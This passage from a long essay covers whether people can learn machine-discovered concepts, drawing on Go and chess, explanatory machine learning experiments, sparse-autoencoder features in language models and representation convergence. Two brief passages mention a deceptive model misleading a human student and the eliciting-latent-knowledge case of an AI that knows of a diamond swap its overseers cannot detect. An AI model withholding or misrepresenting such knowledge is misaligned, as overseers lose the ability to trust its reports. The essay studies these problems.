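These tests make rote memory of whole games an unlikely explanation, but they are less effective at ruling out the copying of shorter sequences or single moves. Much of Go consists of standard local sequences, which can recur in a corner while the rest of the board is new. A player who memorised better corner sequences from a program would therefore improve even in positions that nobody had seen. A move that differs from KataGo's first choice may be its second choice, which the player saw while studying.

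Strong players often choose the same move as a program because it is a good move, so the share of matching moves is not a reliable sign of copying. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that professionals now train daily by replicating the moves a program suggests, and that the top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, matches the program's choice more than 37% of the time. But Shin and colleagues found a 40% match across seven decades of play, including many games from long before such programs existed. The two figures may come from different stages of the game, so they don't show that Shin Jin-seo copies less than his predecessors. The steep rise in agreement after 2017, which *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes, is better evidence of the programs' influence.

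Go professionals also relied on authority before they could consult computers. Beheim describes an opening move that had become popular by the early 1990s and had a respectable record. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the century, called it poor, and it soon vanished from professional play. Players who accept a program's evaluation without knowing the reason for it are also relying on authority, though the programs are much stronger than any human player.

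There is therefore good evidence that players use what the programs taught them, but little evidence that they understand it, because these studies measure moves and not explanations. Researchers could ask professionals why a program's move works and then check whether their explanations help weaker players choose well in similar positions.

### Harder positions and familiar openings

Two later studies examined how much the programs have changed the way people play. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured how much the different parts of a position depend on one another in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*. They had KataGo predict who would finally control each point, added a stone at a random place, and recorded which groups of stones and contested areas changed together. They repeated this many times and combined the results into a single number they call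 strategic tension, which is high when one move can affect several fights at once.

In professional games, tension was roughly level from 1980 to 2007, peaked in 2016–2019 and then settled above its old level. Among amateurs, stronger players have lower tension, so general improvement doesn't explain the increase. Beginners create a lot of tension by starting fights everywhere, and random moves create even more than professionals do. According to Cerioli and colleagues, modern professionals differ because their tension comes from coordinating the whole board, as it does in the games of strong programs.

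The increase began around 2008, when the best programs were still far from superhuman, so AlphaGo can account for only part of it. Professionals have learned to enter more complicated positions, but they make more mistakes as these positions develop, while the programs' error rates seem to stay low.

Beheim's study of the first two moves in 118,348 Go games from 1600 to 2024 shows that the start of the game has changed little since AlphaGo. The mix of openings shifted sharply in 2018, but within a few years it was changing no faster than before AlphaGo, and no new family of openings appeared. A far larger upheaval came in the 1930s, when young professionals, including Go Seigen, tried radically new openings, most of which later fell out of use.

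Beheim's result is consistent with that of Shin and colleagues, who looked at the first 60 moves. Professionals kept their usual first moves and changed the ones that followed. Beheim takes his result as a sign that people and programs had converged. If so, human players had already discovered much of what the programs recommend at the start of a game, and had less to absorb from them there than AlphaGo's defeat of Lee Sedol in 2016 suggested.

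### Chess and Go on the four tests

Grandmasters seem to have learned some of AlphaZero's concepts, even though no human originated them. Go is a slightly less clear case because the 2016 version of AlphaGo started from human games, but its successors did not, and professionals learned from those too. Learners therefore don't need a human originator, at least when they already have a rich set of related concepts. The programs could also do part of an originator's job by responding to any move a player wanted to try. The grandmasters in the chess study couldn't test moves this way, but Schut and colleagues suggest allowing it in future experiments so that players could find out why AlphaZero did not choose the move they preferred.

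Surprisingly, players improved after studying four examples of each chess concept, even though nobody had stated the concepts in words or symbols. People can evidently use a concept without a short, explicit statement of it. Lacking one is more of a handicap for understanding the concept and spreading it, since a grandmaster who has absorbed an unnamed concept can pass it on only by showing someone else the same puzzles. Programs may eventually supply the words. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that superhuman models can now explain their moves in English. Such an explanation could sound convincing without being the real reason for the move, so it would need the same test as the puzzles, which is whether people who read it play better in new positions.

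People can learn both games a little at a time. A chess puzzle takes a few moves to solve, and a Go player can adopt one new corner sequence without changing the rest of their game. Each lesson is useful by itself, even if nobody ever acquires all of a program's skill.

Professional Go players also learned quickly, though under good conditions. Their measured improvement levelled off in less than two years, which is less time than physicists took to produce a standard textbook on quantum mechanics. The players studied full-time, the rules of the game stayed fixed, and they could check a new idea against a program in seconds. It is unclear from the records of their moves whether, when their improvement levelled off, they had learned most of what the programs could teach them or only the easy part.

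## Experiments in teaching people machine-learned rules

Professional Go players improved once they could run superhuman programs, but the records of their moves don't show how much they understood. Researchers can test learning more directly by teaching people one machine-learned rule and asking them to apply it to new cases. The experiment also needs a comparison group that sees examples of the rule but isn't taught it, since some people would work it out on their own.

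Donald Michie, an early AI researcher, set this standard in 1988. In his terms, a weak machine learner makes better predictions as it gets more data, and a strong one also produces a symbolic description of what it has learned. An ultra-strong learner teaches its rule to people, who then do better than they would after studying only the data. Most modern machine learning meets only the weak standard, however accurate its predictions are.

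### A rule that students could apply but not find

Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, reported the first demonstration of a system that meets Michie's standard. The system, Metagol, takes background facts and examples and searches for logical rules that fit every positive example and no negative one. One of its rules is easy to follow on part of a family tree that the researchers used:

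- Jake is the father of Alice and John.
- Alice is the mother of Ted.
- John is the father of Harry.
- Ted is the father of Bob.

Suppose an unnamed relation holds between Jake and Ted, Jake and Harry, and Alice and Bob, but not between Jake and Alice or Jake and Bob. Metagol's rule is that the relation holds between X and Y if some third person Z satisfies one of four clauses:

1. X is the father of Z, and Z is the father of Y.
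2. X is the father of Z, and Z is the mother of Y.
3. X is the mother of Z, and Z is the mother of Y.
4. X is the mother of Z, and Z is the father of Y.

The relation is "grandparent". It holds for Jake and Ted by clause 2, with Alice as Z, and for Alice and Bob by clause 4, with Ted as Z. It does not hold for Jake and Bob, because Z would have to be a child of Jake and a parent of Bob, and neither of Jake's children, Alice and John, is Bob's parent.

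The researchers disguised the same relation as invented chemistry, with two-letter codes instead of names, and tested 43 cognitive science students. Of the 22 who first tried to find the rule from examples, 13 wrote an answer and one was right. The 21 who did not find it averaged 1.76 out of 7 on questions that required the rule. After reading Metagol's version, they averaged 5.24 on a similar test. The remaining 21 students read the rule without trying to find it first and averaged 4.33, which is not significantly lower, so earlier practice does not explain the improvement.

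The first score is oddly low, since five of the seven questions had yes-or-no answers and guessing on those would have earned 2.5 points on average. Some students probably gave no answer until they had a rule to apply, which would exaggerate the gain, although 5.24 is still well above what guessing would earn. The students had studied logic programming, so they could read the notation, and they already had the concept of a grandparent. The experiment therefore shows that people can apply a rule they could not find themselves, but it does not show that they can learn a new concept this way.

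### How long a useful rule can be

A correct explanation can also make people worse at a task. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) taught people the Island Game, a disguised version of noughts and crosses. Players take turns claiming nine territories and win by holding all three territories on an island or three with the same resource. A player has a pair when they hold two of the three territories needed to win and the third is free.

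The researchers analysed 58 online participants with middling initial scores. Half saw only worked positions with the right answers, and the other half also saw explanations based on rules that a program had learned.

| Position | Learned strategy | Effect of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Win in one move | Complete a set of three | No clear effect |
| Win in two moves | Make two pairs while the opponent has none | Higher scores than with examples alone |
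| Win in three moves | Make one pair, let the opponent block it, then use the two-move strategy | Lower scores |

Ai and colleagues explain this pattern with a "cognitive window", two conditions that a useful explanation must meet. One is that applying the rule must take less mental effort than solving the problem without it. The two-move rule meets this condition because counting pairs is easier than imagining every reply, whereas the one-move rule saves no effort.

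The rule must also be short enough to learn. The researchers assume that people learn by searching through possible rules. With *m* templates for a clause, *p* basic terms and at most *j* conditions per clause, the number of possible programs with *n* clauses is roughly *m*<sup>*n*</sup>*p*<sup>(1+*j*)*n*</sup>. In the Island Game *m* is 4, *p* is 2 and *j* is 2, so each extra clause multiplies the number by 4 × 2³ = 32. There are 1,024 possible programs with two clauses and about a million with four. The three-move rule has seven clauses when written out in full, and there are about 34 billion possible programs of that length. People who remember only part of such a rule may play worse than people who rely on their own judgement.

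To estimate how long a rule people could learn, the researchers asked participants to describe their strategies in writing. The descriptions suggested a maximum of about two clauses for the 30 online participants and four for the 13 students. This is the best experimental evidence on how much machine-learned knowledge a person can take in at once, but it is weak because the samples were small and people can often use a strategy they describe badly. The longest rule also applied to the hardest positions, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of length from that of difficulty.

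Even if the limit is accurate, it applies to one short session. University students learn far more than four clauses of quantum mechanics, because their teachers divide it into lessons. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2022) tested this approach with merge sort, which sorts a list by repeatedly combining shorter sorted lists. A program that already has rules for combining two lists needs three more rules to sort, while one that starts from nothing needs five.

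The participants, who had no programming background, sorted better if they learned to merge before practising sorting than if they did the reverse. Some rediscovered efficient sorting strategies on their own. Teaching merging separately raises the total from five rules to six, but splits them into two lessons of three. For the test of size, the length of each lesson therefore seems to matter more than the total. A very long machine-learned concept could still be learnable if it divides into parts that make sense separately.

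### Explanations written by language models

In the earlier experiments, researchers wrote templates by hand to turn each learned program into English. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) tried to automate this step. Their program had learned to find a faulty gate in an electrical circuit. The best strategy is to choose the test that divides the suspect gates most evenly, because either result then rules out about half of them.

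The researchers scored each choice by the information it was expected to provide. If a fraction *p* of the suspects falls in the smaller group, this is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

With eight suspects, a test that splits them into two groups of four provides 1 bit of information, while one that separates a single suspect from the other seven provides 0.54 bits. The researchers then rescaled the scores so the best available test always scored 1.

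The analysis included 144 participants. Forty studied examples alone, 62 also read explanations written by language models, and 42 also read short explanations written by experts. All then answered 15 questions about circuits, water pipes and searching an ordered list, which call for the same strategy. The three groups did not differ significantly on any type of problem. If the explanations had no effect, differences at least as large as those observed would occur 32% of the time for circuits, 85% for water pipes and 41% for lists.

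The expert explanations did not help on the main measure either, but they may have helped some people. Among the 56 participants who did well on their first question, those who read the expert explanations scored about one standard deviation higher on circuits than those who had only examples. The model-written explanations gave no such advantage. This comparison was exploratory and the groups were small, so the result is tentative and would need another experiment to confirm it.

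Ai and colleagues blame the complexity of the model-written explanations. The experts explained the final step in 38 words, which amount to "choose the test whose smaller group is largest". The language model used more than 300 words and introduced a "Test Point Evaluator", a "Circuit Divider", a "Group Size Calculator" and an "Optimal Test Finder". An explanation that a different model wrote for an earlier step may also have misled people. In these circuits, the bulb lights only if every gate between the test point and the bulb works, but according to the explanation, a gate that receives power from the test point and from elsewhere could still be faulty after the test succeeds.

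The researchers had used three language models as judges to help choose the explanations, and two of the three had also written explanations. The judges rated the model-written explanations above the handwritten templates that had taught people successfully in the earlier experiments. The models date from early 2025, and current ones may well write better explanations, but their developers would have to test those explanations on people, since the language models' ratings were a poor guide to what people learned.

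### The machine as a teacher

Better machine teachers would give optimists a good reply to Carter's worry that AI will produce concepts faster than people can absorb them. When psychologists adopted significance testing after the war, universities were short of qualified teachers. If the system that discovers a concept can also teach it, every learner could have a private tutor from the first day, and the supply of teachers would keep up with the discoveries. A tutor might also shorten the 190 to 250 hours that a student now spends on quantum mechanics, but learning would still take time, and students' time would not grow with the number of discoveries.

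*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea furthest. Interpretability researchers usually inspect a model's internals themselves. In agentic interpretability, the model helps by talking with a person, tracking what they know and adapting its explanations to match. For instance, a future chess program might detect that a player understands sacrifices but not slow positional play, and design puzzles to fill that gap.

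One proposal is to test the learner on new cases. If a concept assigns a value *c* = *f*(*x*, *y*) to an input *x* and a model's output *y*, the learner predicts the value and the researcher compares the prediction with *c*. Someone who has learned a model's standard for a good answer should be able to predict its ratings of answers they have not seen. If nobody can look up the correct value, researchers can instead measure performance on a task, for example by using a chess player's rating.

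This is a good test of whether learners can use a concept, and it would expose explanations that merely sound convincing. It is a weaker test of understanding, because a learner might predict correctly from a superficial cue. A harder version would test learners on cases where the cue and the concept lead to different predictions.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that models often cannot report why they behave as they do. A deceptive model could also mislead its student, so they recommend inspecting the model's internals directly when the stakes are high. Trials with people are expensive, and hard to repeat because each conversation takes its own course. Kim and colleagues suggest using language models as stand-in students during development, but the circuit experiment gives reason to doubt that this would work. Their examples are hypothetical, and they report no trial with human learners.

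### New words for machine concepts

A tutor also needs a way to refer to a concept that has no name. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) identifies this as a general challenge for machine-driven science, which will need a vocabulary that human scientists can understand. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose inventing words. They accept that a long description in ordinary language might capture any machine concept. But conversation would be slow if people had to describe a house every time they mentioned one, and they could not form words such as "houseboat".

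One method adds a word to a language model's vocabulary and adjusts only the numbers that represent that word, until the model responds to it as a set of examples illustrates. In one experiment, researchers had the model Gemma score its own answers, then trained a word to stand for whatever it scored highly. The answers it preferred included an effusive recipe for tiramisu. When the researchers used the new word to ask for "extremely" good answers, Gemma gave them an average score of 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2 for answers that were "extremely not" good.

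In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) then asked a model to explain such words. They checked each explanation by replacing the word with it and measuring whether the model behaved the same way. For seven simple concepts, such as short or flattering answers, the new words produced on average 92% of the intended change in behaviour, and the model's longer descriptions of them produced 83%.

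Some of the explanations worked only on machines. Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for a word that meant "in a single sentence". When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average length of Gemma's replies fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Gemini also gave much shorter replies. People don't take "lack" to mean brevity, so a description that shortens models' replies as intended may still be useless for teaching people.

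In another experiment from Muggleton and colleagues' paper, 78 students answered questions about four family relations defined by unnamed rules. Those who correctly identified "ancestor" averaged 5.75 out of 7, and those who gave a wrong name averaged 3.08. But asking students to think of a name before they answered did not help, so a correct name may be more a sign of understanding than a cause of it. The researchers also tried adding a word for "parent", which shortened the definition of "great-grandparent" from eight clauses to three. This helped only weakly at most, and only when the relations were in code and students had not yet tried to name them.

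### Teaching difficult material

Ross King helped to develop Adam, a robot that formed and tested its own hypotheses about yeast genes. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, he describes the Nobel Turing Challenge, which aims for AI systems that can make Nobel-quality discoveries by 2050. A system could make such discoveries and still not meet Michie's ultra-strong standard if it could not teach scientists what it had found. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) gives a reason to want this teaching. It argues that one indispensable aim of science is lasting understanding that people share, and that knowledge does not achieve this merely by existing somewhere. That argument does not show that machines can teach well enough to meet Michie's standard.

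The best experimental evidence on difficult material is still the study in which four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero's puzzles, but it had no comparison group. In mathematics, specialists already use AI to help them read AI-written proofs, but their successes do not show how much they would have understood without it. Researchers could find out by giving two groups of mathematicians the same machine-written proof and giving only one group an AI tutor. They could then ask both groups to adapt the proof's main idea to a new problem without AI help.

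## Features inside language models

Researchers have to find a language model's concepts before they can teach them, whereas in most of the teaching experiments they already had the rule they wanted people to learn. A model may have millions of concepts, which makes language models a harder case for the test of size than chess or Go. Language models are also a test of origin, because nobody knows whether the concepts that training produces will stay close to human ones as models improve.

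### How a sparse autoencoder works

Each layer of a language model represents every token (a word or part of a word) in a text as a long list of numbers, called the model's activity. A single number seldom corresponds to anything recognisable. The usual explanation is that the model has more concepts than numbers to store them in, so it represents each concept as a direction in its activity and lets the directions overlap slightly. This works if only a few concepts matter at a time. A feature is a direction that responds to one recognisable property of the input.

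A sparse autoencoder is a second network that searches for these directions. It approximates the activity **x** by a sum

**x̂** = **b** + *f*₁**d**₁ + *f*₂**d**₂ + …,

where each **d** is a direction of length 1, each *f* is zero or a positive number showing how strongly that feature is present, and **b** is a fixed starting point. The full set of directions is the dictionary, and researchers choose its size in advance. Training then adjusts the autoencoder to make this quantity as small as possible on average:

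‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …).

The first term measures how far the approximation is from the real activity. The second penalizes the autoencoder for using many features at once, and λ sets how heavy the penalty is.

Suppose the activity is (3, 4), and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0) for "red" and (0, 1) for "triangle". Using 3 of the first and 4 of the second reproduces the activity exactly, with a penalty of 7λ. If the dictionary also contains the direction (0.6, 0.8), using 5 of that direction alone gives the same result with a penalty of only 5λ. An autoencoder with spare capacity will therefore tend to add a feature for red triangles if they are common in its data, whether or not the language model represents them as a separate concept.

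### From one million features to 34 million

Until 2024 it was unclear whether this method would work on a large commercial model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied it to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. One feature they found responds to mistakes in code, including a misspelt variable name in three programming languages and division by zero, but not to a misspelling in an English sentence. When the researchers strengthened this feature, the model reported an error in code that had none. When they suppressed it, the model responded to faulty code with the output that the corrected code would have produced.

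The researchers trained dictionaries of three sizes. Many of the features were "dead", meaning they did not respond to any of 10 million tokens. The last column of the table shows how long one person would need to read about the live features, at one minute each and 2,000 working hours a year.

| Features in dictionary | Dead | Live features | Working years to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million | 9 |
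| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | 23 |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million | 98 |

The largest dictionary was still incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the London boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had its own feature depended mainly on how often it appeared in the text. Roughly, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live features. The researchers thought that they were probably orders of magnitude short of the full number of features, and that finding them all with their methods would take more computing power than training the model had.

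Recent public releases cover many more layers and models. *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) provides autoencoders for every layer of five Google models, the largest with 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does the same for two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, at three places in each layer. The smaller of the two has only 1.7 billion parameters and 28 layers, but a full set of its autoencoders lists about 5.5 million features, with about 65,000 at each place.

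Researchers disagree about how much further to develop the method. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says that the team behind the release has given fundamental research on such tools a lower priority, whereas Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for June 2026 describes a new variant.

None of these figures is a count of the concepts in a model. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that researchers choose the size of a dictionary, and that the number of features in the model is unknown.

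### Reading 34 million features

A person who spent one minute reading each of 34 million features would need about 567,000 hours, or some 280 working years. Those features come from one layer of a model from 2024, and a minute is hardly enough to study an unfamiliar concept. A team of 280 people could finish in a year, but each would know less than half a per cent of the features.

An optimist can reply that a language model can do the reading instead of people. It can read the passages that activate a feature, write a description, and use that description to predict how the feature will respond to new passages. Templeton and colleagues used Claude 3 Opus, a larger model than the one they were studying, in this way.

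Someone who wants to know why a model gave a particular answer may need only a handful of features. On average, fewer than 300 are active on a given token, and researchers can rank those by their effect on the output. In one example, the prompt said that John wanted to be alone, and the model had to complete a statement about how he felt. Of the two features that contributed most to the answer "sad", one responded to a wish to be alone and the other to sadness.

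This is a good answer for people who are checking a model's behaviour, because they know which output they want to explain. People would use Microscope AI to learn things they don't know, so they can't always tell in advance which features to look at. They would depend on the automatic descriptions to find the interesting ones, and those descriptions can be misleading. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects to naming features after the examples that activate them most strongly. The best-known feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responds most strongly to the Golden Gate Bridge, but most of the passages that activate it have nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues also found that features are less specific when they are weakly active, though they note that strong activity influences the model's behaviour most.

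Labels could be less accurate for unfamiliar concepts, because a labelling model writes in ordinary language and may give such a concept the nearest familiar name. A reader searching the list of labels would then overlook it. Testing the label on new passages would reveal the error only if the concept and the familiar name led to different predictions for those passages.

### Whether there is one correct list

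A list of features is harder to learn from when its entries depend on how it was made. Length is a smaller problem, because people can divide up a long list or search it by computer. The smallest of Anthropic's three dictionaries has one feature that responds to San Francisco, the middle one has two, and the largest has eleven more specific ones. Some of the growth was real discovery, since the two larger dictionaries have features for earthquakes that the smallest lacks. But the increase in San Francisco features does not show whether the model has one concept of the city or eleven.

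Larger dictionaries can also be worse. He and colleagues replaced a Qwen3 model's activity with the autoencoder's approximation and measured how much of the model's performance remained. For one part of each layer, the results were less stable with 65,000 features than with 16,000. The researchers suggest that the larger dictionary broke stable features into inconsistent fragments, and that specific features responded in some cases in place of general ones. For example, a feature for animals might stop responding to dogs once dogs have their own feature, which would make the label "animals" wrong.

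*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites work by Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose which found that autoencoders learn different features even when trained on identical data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that if two features always occur together, no autoencoder can reliably separate them just by reconstructing the activity. In the earlier example, if the model were given only red triangles, nothing in its activity would show that "red" and "triangle" were separate.

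*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) compares counting features to measuring a coastline, which gets longer as the ruler gets shorter. It tests whether the feature count similarly keeps rising as the dictionary grows, using a small network whose simple task limits how many meaningful features it can have. With a suitable penalty, the count levelled off even as the dictionary grew to 16 times the size of the layer. With a very weak penalty it kept rising, and with a very strong one the features disappeared. A network can therefore have a natural feature count, and careful researchers can find it. But they could recognise the right penalty because they knew roughly how many features to expect, and nobody knows that for a language model.

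Autoencoders also leave part of the activity unexplained. The three that Anthropic trained on Claude 3 Sonnet's middle layer left up to 35% of the variation in its activity unexplained. As with Schwartz's top quarks, the size of the remainder doesn't show whether it contains important concepts.

### A network with a short explanation

Researchers trained a small network on modular arithmetic, the kind used on a clock, where 9 + 5 makes 2. A few lines of school trigonometry explain how the network works.

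The network represents each number as an angle. On a 12-hour clock, every hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. It stores the sine and cosine of each angle and combines them using two identities:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

For 9 and 5, the cosine of the sum is 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the sine is (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. The angle with this sine and cosine is 60°, or 2 o'clock. The network never has to subtract 12, because a full turn leaves an angle's sine and cosine unchanged.

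The network then gives each possible answer a score of cos(α + β − γ), where γ is the angle of that answer. The correct answer, 2, scores 1, but its neighbours, 1 and 3, score almost as high, at 0.87. To widen the gap, the network uses several circles with the numbers spaced differently. Suppose a second circle places each number 150° further round than the last. On that circle, 1 and 3 score −0.87, so their totals are 0, while 2 scores 1 again, for a total of 2. The best wrong answers are now 0 and 4, whose totals are only 1.

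Anyone who knows trigonometry can follow this method and adapt it to a clock of another size, so it meets the standard for understanding. It also does well on the tests of statement and size. But the task had an exact mathematical structure, and the trigonometric identities are centuries old. Much of the information in a language model has no such structure. For example, the names of the London boroughs are separate facts, and no formula would shorten the list.

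The millions of features may therefore reflect how many things a language model represents more than how difficult they are. Similarly, most readers could follow most articles in a large encyclopaedia, though nobody has read them all. The experiments on teaching people to sort lists suggested that the length of each lesson matters more than the total, and a feature for a bridge or a coding error would take only a very short lesson to teach. To explain how a model reasons, however, researchers need to know how its features affect one another as well as what each one represents.

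### Olah's forecast

The features that Templeton and colleagues describe are mostly familiar, such as cities, famous people and sadness. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Hubinger reports Olah's forecast that this will not last. In Olah's account, very simple models are easy to understand, but somewhat larger ones are confusing because they lack the capacity to represent a concept fully and rely on muddled approximations. As models improve further, their concepts become clearer. Olah had seen this in image recognition, where the InceptionV1 network was both better and easier to interpret than the earlier AlexNet. He expected the trend to continue until models reached roughly human ability, after which their concepts would still be crisp but increasingly alien.

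The code-error feature fits the first half of the forecast, since it activates on many kinds of mistake in several programming languages but not on ordinary misspellings. The second half is harder to check. Templeton and colleagues chose their first examples because they were easy to interpret, so those examples are weak evidence of how common alien features are. The method may also be poor at finding such features, because a dictionary picks up common concepts first, and concepts that people lack may well be ones the model seldom uses, for instance only in advanced mathematics. Models now outperform people in parts of mathematics, so researchers could test the forecast by comparing how well people can interpret features from that work and features from everyday text.

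Hubinger thinks these concepts seem alien only to people working without AI, and that people with AI assistance might continue to understand models as they improve. The model itself is an obvious choice of assistant, but it may have access to only part of what it has learned. According to a summary of Anthropic research from July 2026, relayed in RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, Claude has a small set of representations it can report on and reason with, and a much larger amount of automatic processing underneath. If the alien concepts are in the automatic part, Claude could use them without being able to teach them to people.

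### Training compared with science

Olah based his forecast on a trend, and *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives a reason it might come true. The paper describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond and predicts what the security camera will show. The system may know that a thief has replaced the diamond with a fake, and the problem is how to train it to report the swap when the people checking its answers can't detect it.

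One solution is for AI assistants to help people do science faster, until people understand everything the guard system understands. The report's objection is that training and science are different ways of acquiring knowledge. Training by gradient descent makes many small adjustments to a network and keeps whatever improves its predictions, whether or not anyone could follow the change. Scientists revise their theories in steps they understand, so there is no reason to expect both to reach the same knowledge with the same effort. The report's example is AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Training a more powerful AlphaFold might cost far less than training a system that could explain why a protein folds as it does.

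The next proposal is to search directly for the changes to people's picture of the world that would most improve their predictions. But the picture that predicts best might not include familiar things such as diamonds, in which case people could not use it to answer their original question.

Christiano and colleagues wanted methods that work in the worst case, so a counterexample only had to be plausible. They do not claim that training usually produces knowledge beyond the reach of science. Their first objection also depends on wanting a method that needs only slightly more computation than training the system itself, so it would still hold if people could learn everything the system knows with ten times the computation. The extra computation does matter to people deciding whether to rely on microscope AI, because a competitor could use the system without waiting for anyone to understand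 it.

They also offer a hopeful reply. People can examine a network, so they don't have to rediscover what it has learned. The report compares this to aliens handing us the program that runs our universe. Working out its rules ourselves might have taken tens of thousands of years, but with the code we might match its parts to familiar objects in a few years, and our understanding might then "click into place". Beltrami did something like this when he recognised Lobachevsky's geometry inside a circle. The authors were not satisfied with this reply, because they wanted a procedure for recognising the right match in any network and didn't have one.

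### Whether different networks learn the same concepts

A more general reply to Olah is that the world limits how alien a good model can be. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They argue that the more tasks a representation must support, the fewer representations will work, so models have fewer ways to differ as they become more general. They also point to research finding similarities between neural networks and brains. If networks and people are approaching the same representation, machine-learned concepts should have human counterparts.

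Their main evidence comes from comparing language models trained only on text with vision models trained only on images. They took 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the ten others that the vision model represented most similarly, then did the same for its caption in the language model. They measured how alike two models were by how much these lists overlapped. Better language models were more similar to vision models by this measure.

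The agreement was small, however, and later tests weakened the result. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, found an average overlap of 0.135 for one pair of models, which is between one and two shared neighbours out of ten. When they searched 15 million pictures instead of 1,024, the overlap fell to 0.008. In a small collection, both models may choose the same neighbour because there is nothing closer. In a large one, the vision model might match a photograph of a car with cars seen from the same angle, while the language model matches its caption with captions about the same make. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the models share broad categories but organise the details differently.

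In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) examined a different kind of measure, which compares the similarities among all the items at once. Larger networks can score higher on it by chance, because they have more numbers per item and more layers from which to pick the best match. They estimated this effect by shuffling the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures. After they corrected for it, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45, but it stayed near 0.85 with the nearest-neighbour measure. They therefore think models are converging on which things are close to each other, but not on the overall arrangement.

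The most recent comparison qualifies both results. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show that a fixed number of neighbours covers a smaller region as the collection grows, so the larger test compares finer details. If the number of neighbours grows in proportion to the collection, agreement stays nearly stable. They also trace the weaker overall trend partly to how Gröger and colleagues corrected for choosing the best-matching layers. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead, similarity still rose with the size of the language model, so they consider overall convergence an open question. This explains why the studies seem to conflict, but it does not support the strong form of the hypothesis because, as Koepke and colleagues point out, identical representations would agree at every level of detail.

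Other critics question what the agreement means. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with random, untrained settings were more alike than trained ones, scoring 0.864 against 0.612 on a common similarity measure. Some of the similarity must therefore come from the networks' shared design rather than anything they learned about the world. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but accepts that there is no consensus on what the models are converging towards.

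The level of detail matters most for the test of origin. There is good evidence that different networks share broad categories such as cars and animals, but people already have these concepts. Like the human chess concepts inside AlphaZero, they give people a starting point for studying a network. A concept that people lack is more likely to be a fine distinction, and networks match least on those. Even a close match between networks would not show that people share their concepts or could learn them, because two networks might have the same alien concept. Studies of brains are more relevant to that question, but those that Huh and colleagues cite mostly concern vision and language, which people are already good at.

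## Two machine results that people came to understand

Starting from a problem that a machine has already solved is easier than searching a language model for new concepts, because people know that the solution works and only have to find out why. How long that takes may depend on whether the solution comes with reasons. Since about 2015, the physicist Mario Krenn has designed experiments with computer programs that return a plan of the equipment but no explanation. In September 2026, an AI system proved the Komlós conjecture with an argument that mathematicians could read.

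### Experiments designed by computer

Krenn works with entangled photons, particles of light whose measured properties are correlated more closely than classical physics allows. One of his aims was to produce three photons in the state

(|0,0,0⟩ + |1,1,1⟩ + |2,2,2⟩)/√3.

The numbers in each term are the results of measuring the three photons. All three photons therefore give the same result, which is 0, 1 or 2 with probability (1/√3)² = 1/3 each. Physicists knew how to make such a state with two possible results but had no workable plan for one with three possible results.

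Krenn, Malik and colleagues (2015), in *Automated Search for new Quantum Experiments*, gave the problem to a program called Melvin. The program starts with two crystals that each emit a pair of photons. It places mirrors, beam splitters, prisms and other standard components at random in the photons' paths, calculates the resulting state, and checks it against the researchers' criteria. If the layout fails, Melvin starts again; otherwise, it removes unnecessary components and reports what is left. It can also store a successful layout and reuse it as a single component. On a separate task, Melvin found two kinds of design within eight hours in each of ten runs with this ability, but found neither in 250 hours without it.

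The entanglement problem had about 10<sup>15</sup> possible layouts. Trying one per second would take a physicist about 32 million years. Melvin sampled them for about 150 hours on a laptop and found 51 that produce different kinds of entangled state, including the one above. *Computer-inspired Quantum Experiments* (Krenn, Erhard and Zeilinger, 2020) reports that experimenters produced that state in a laboratory more than three years later.

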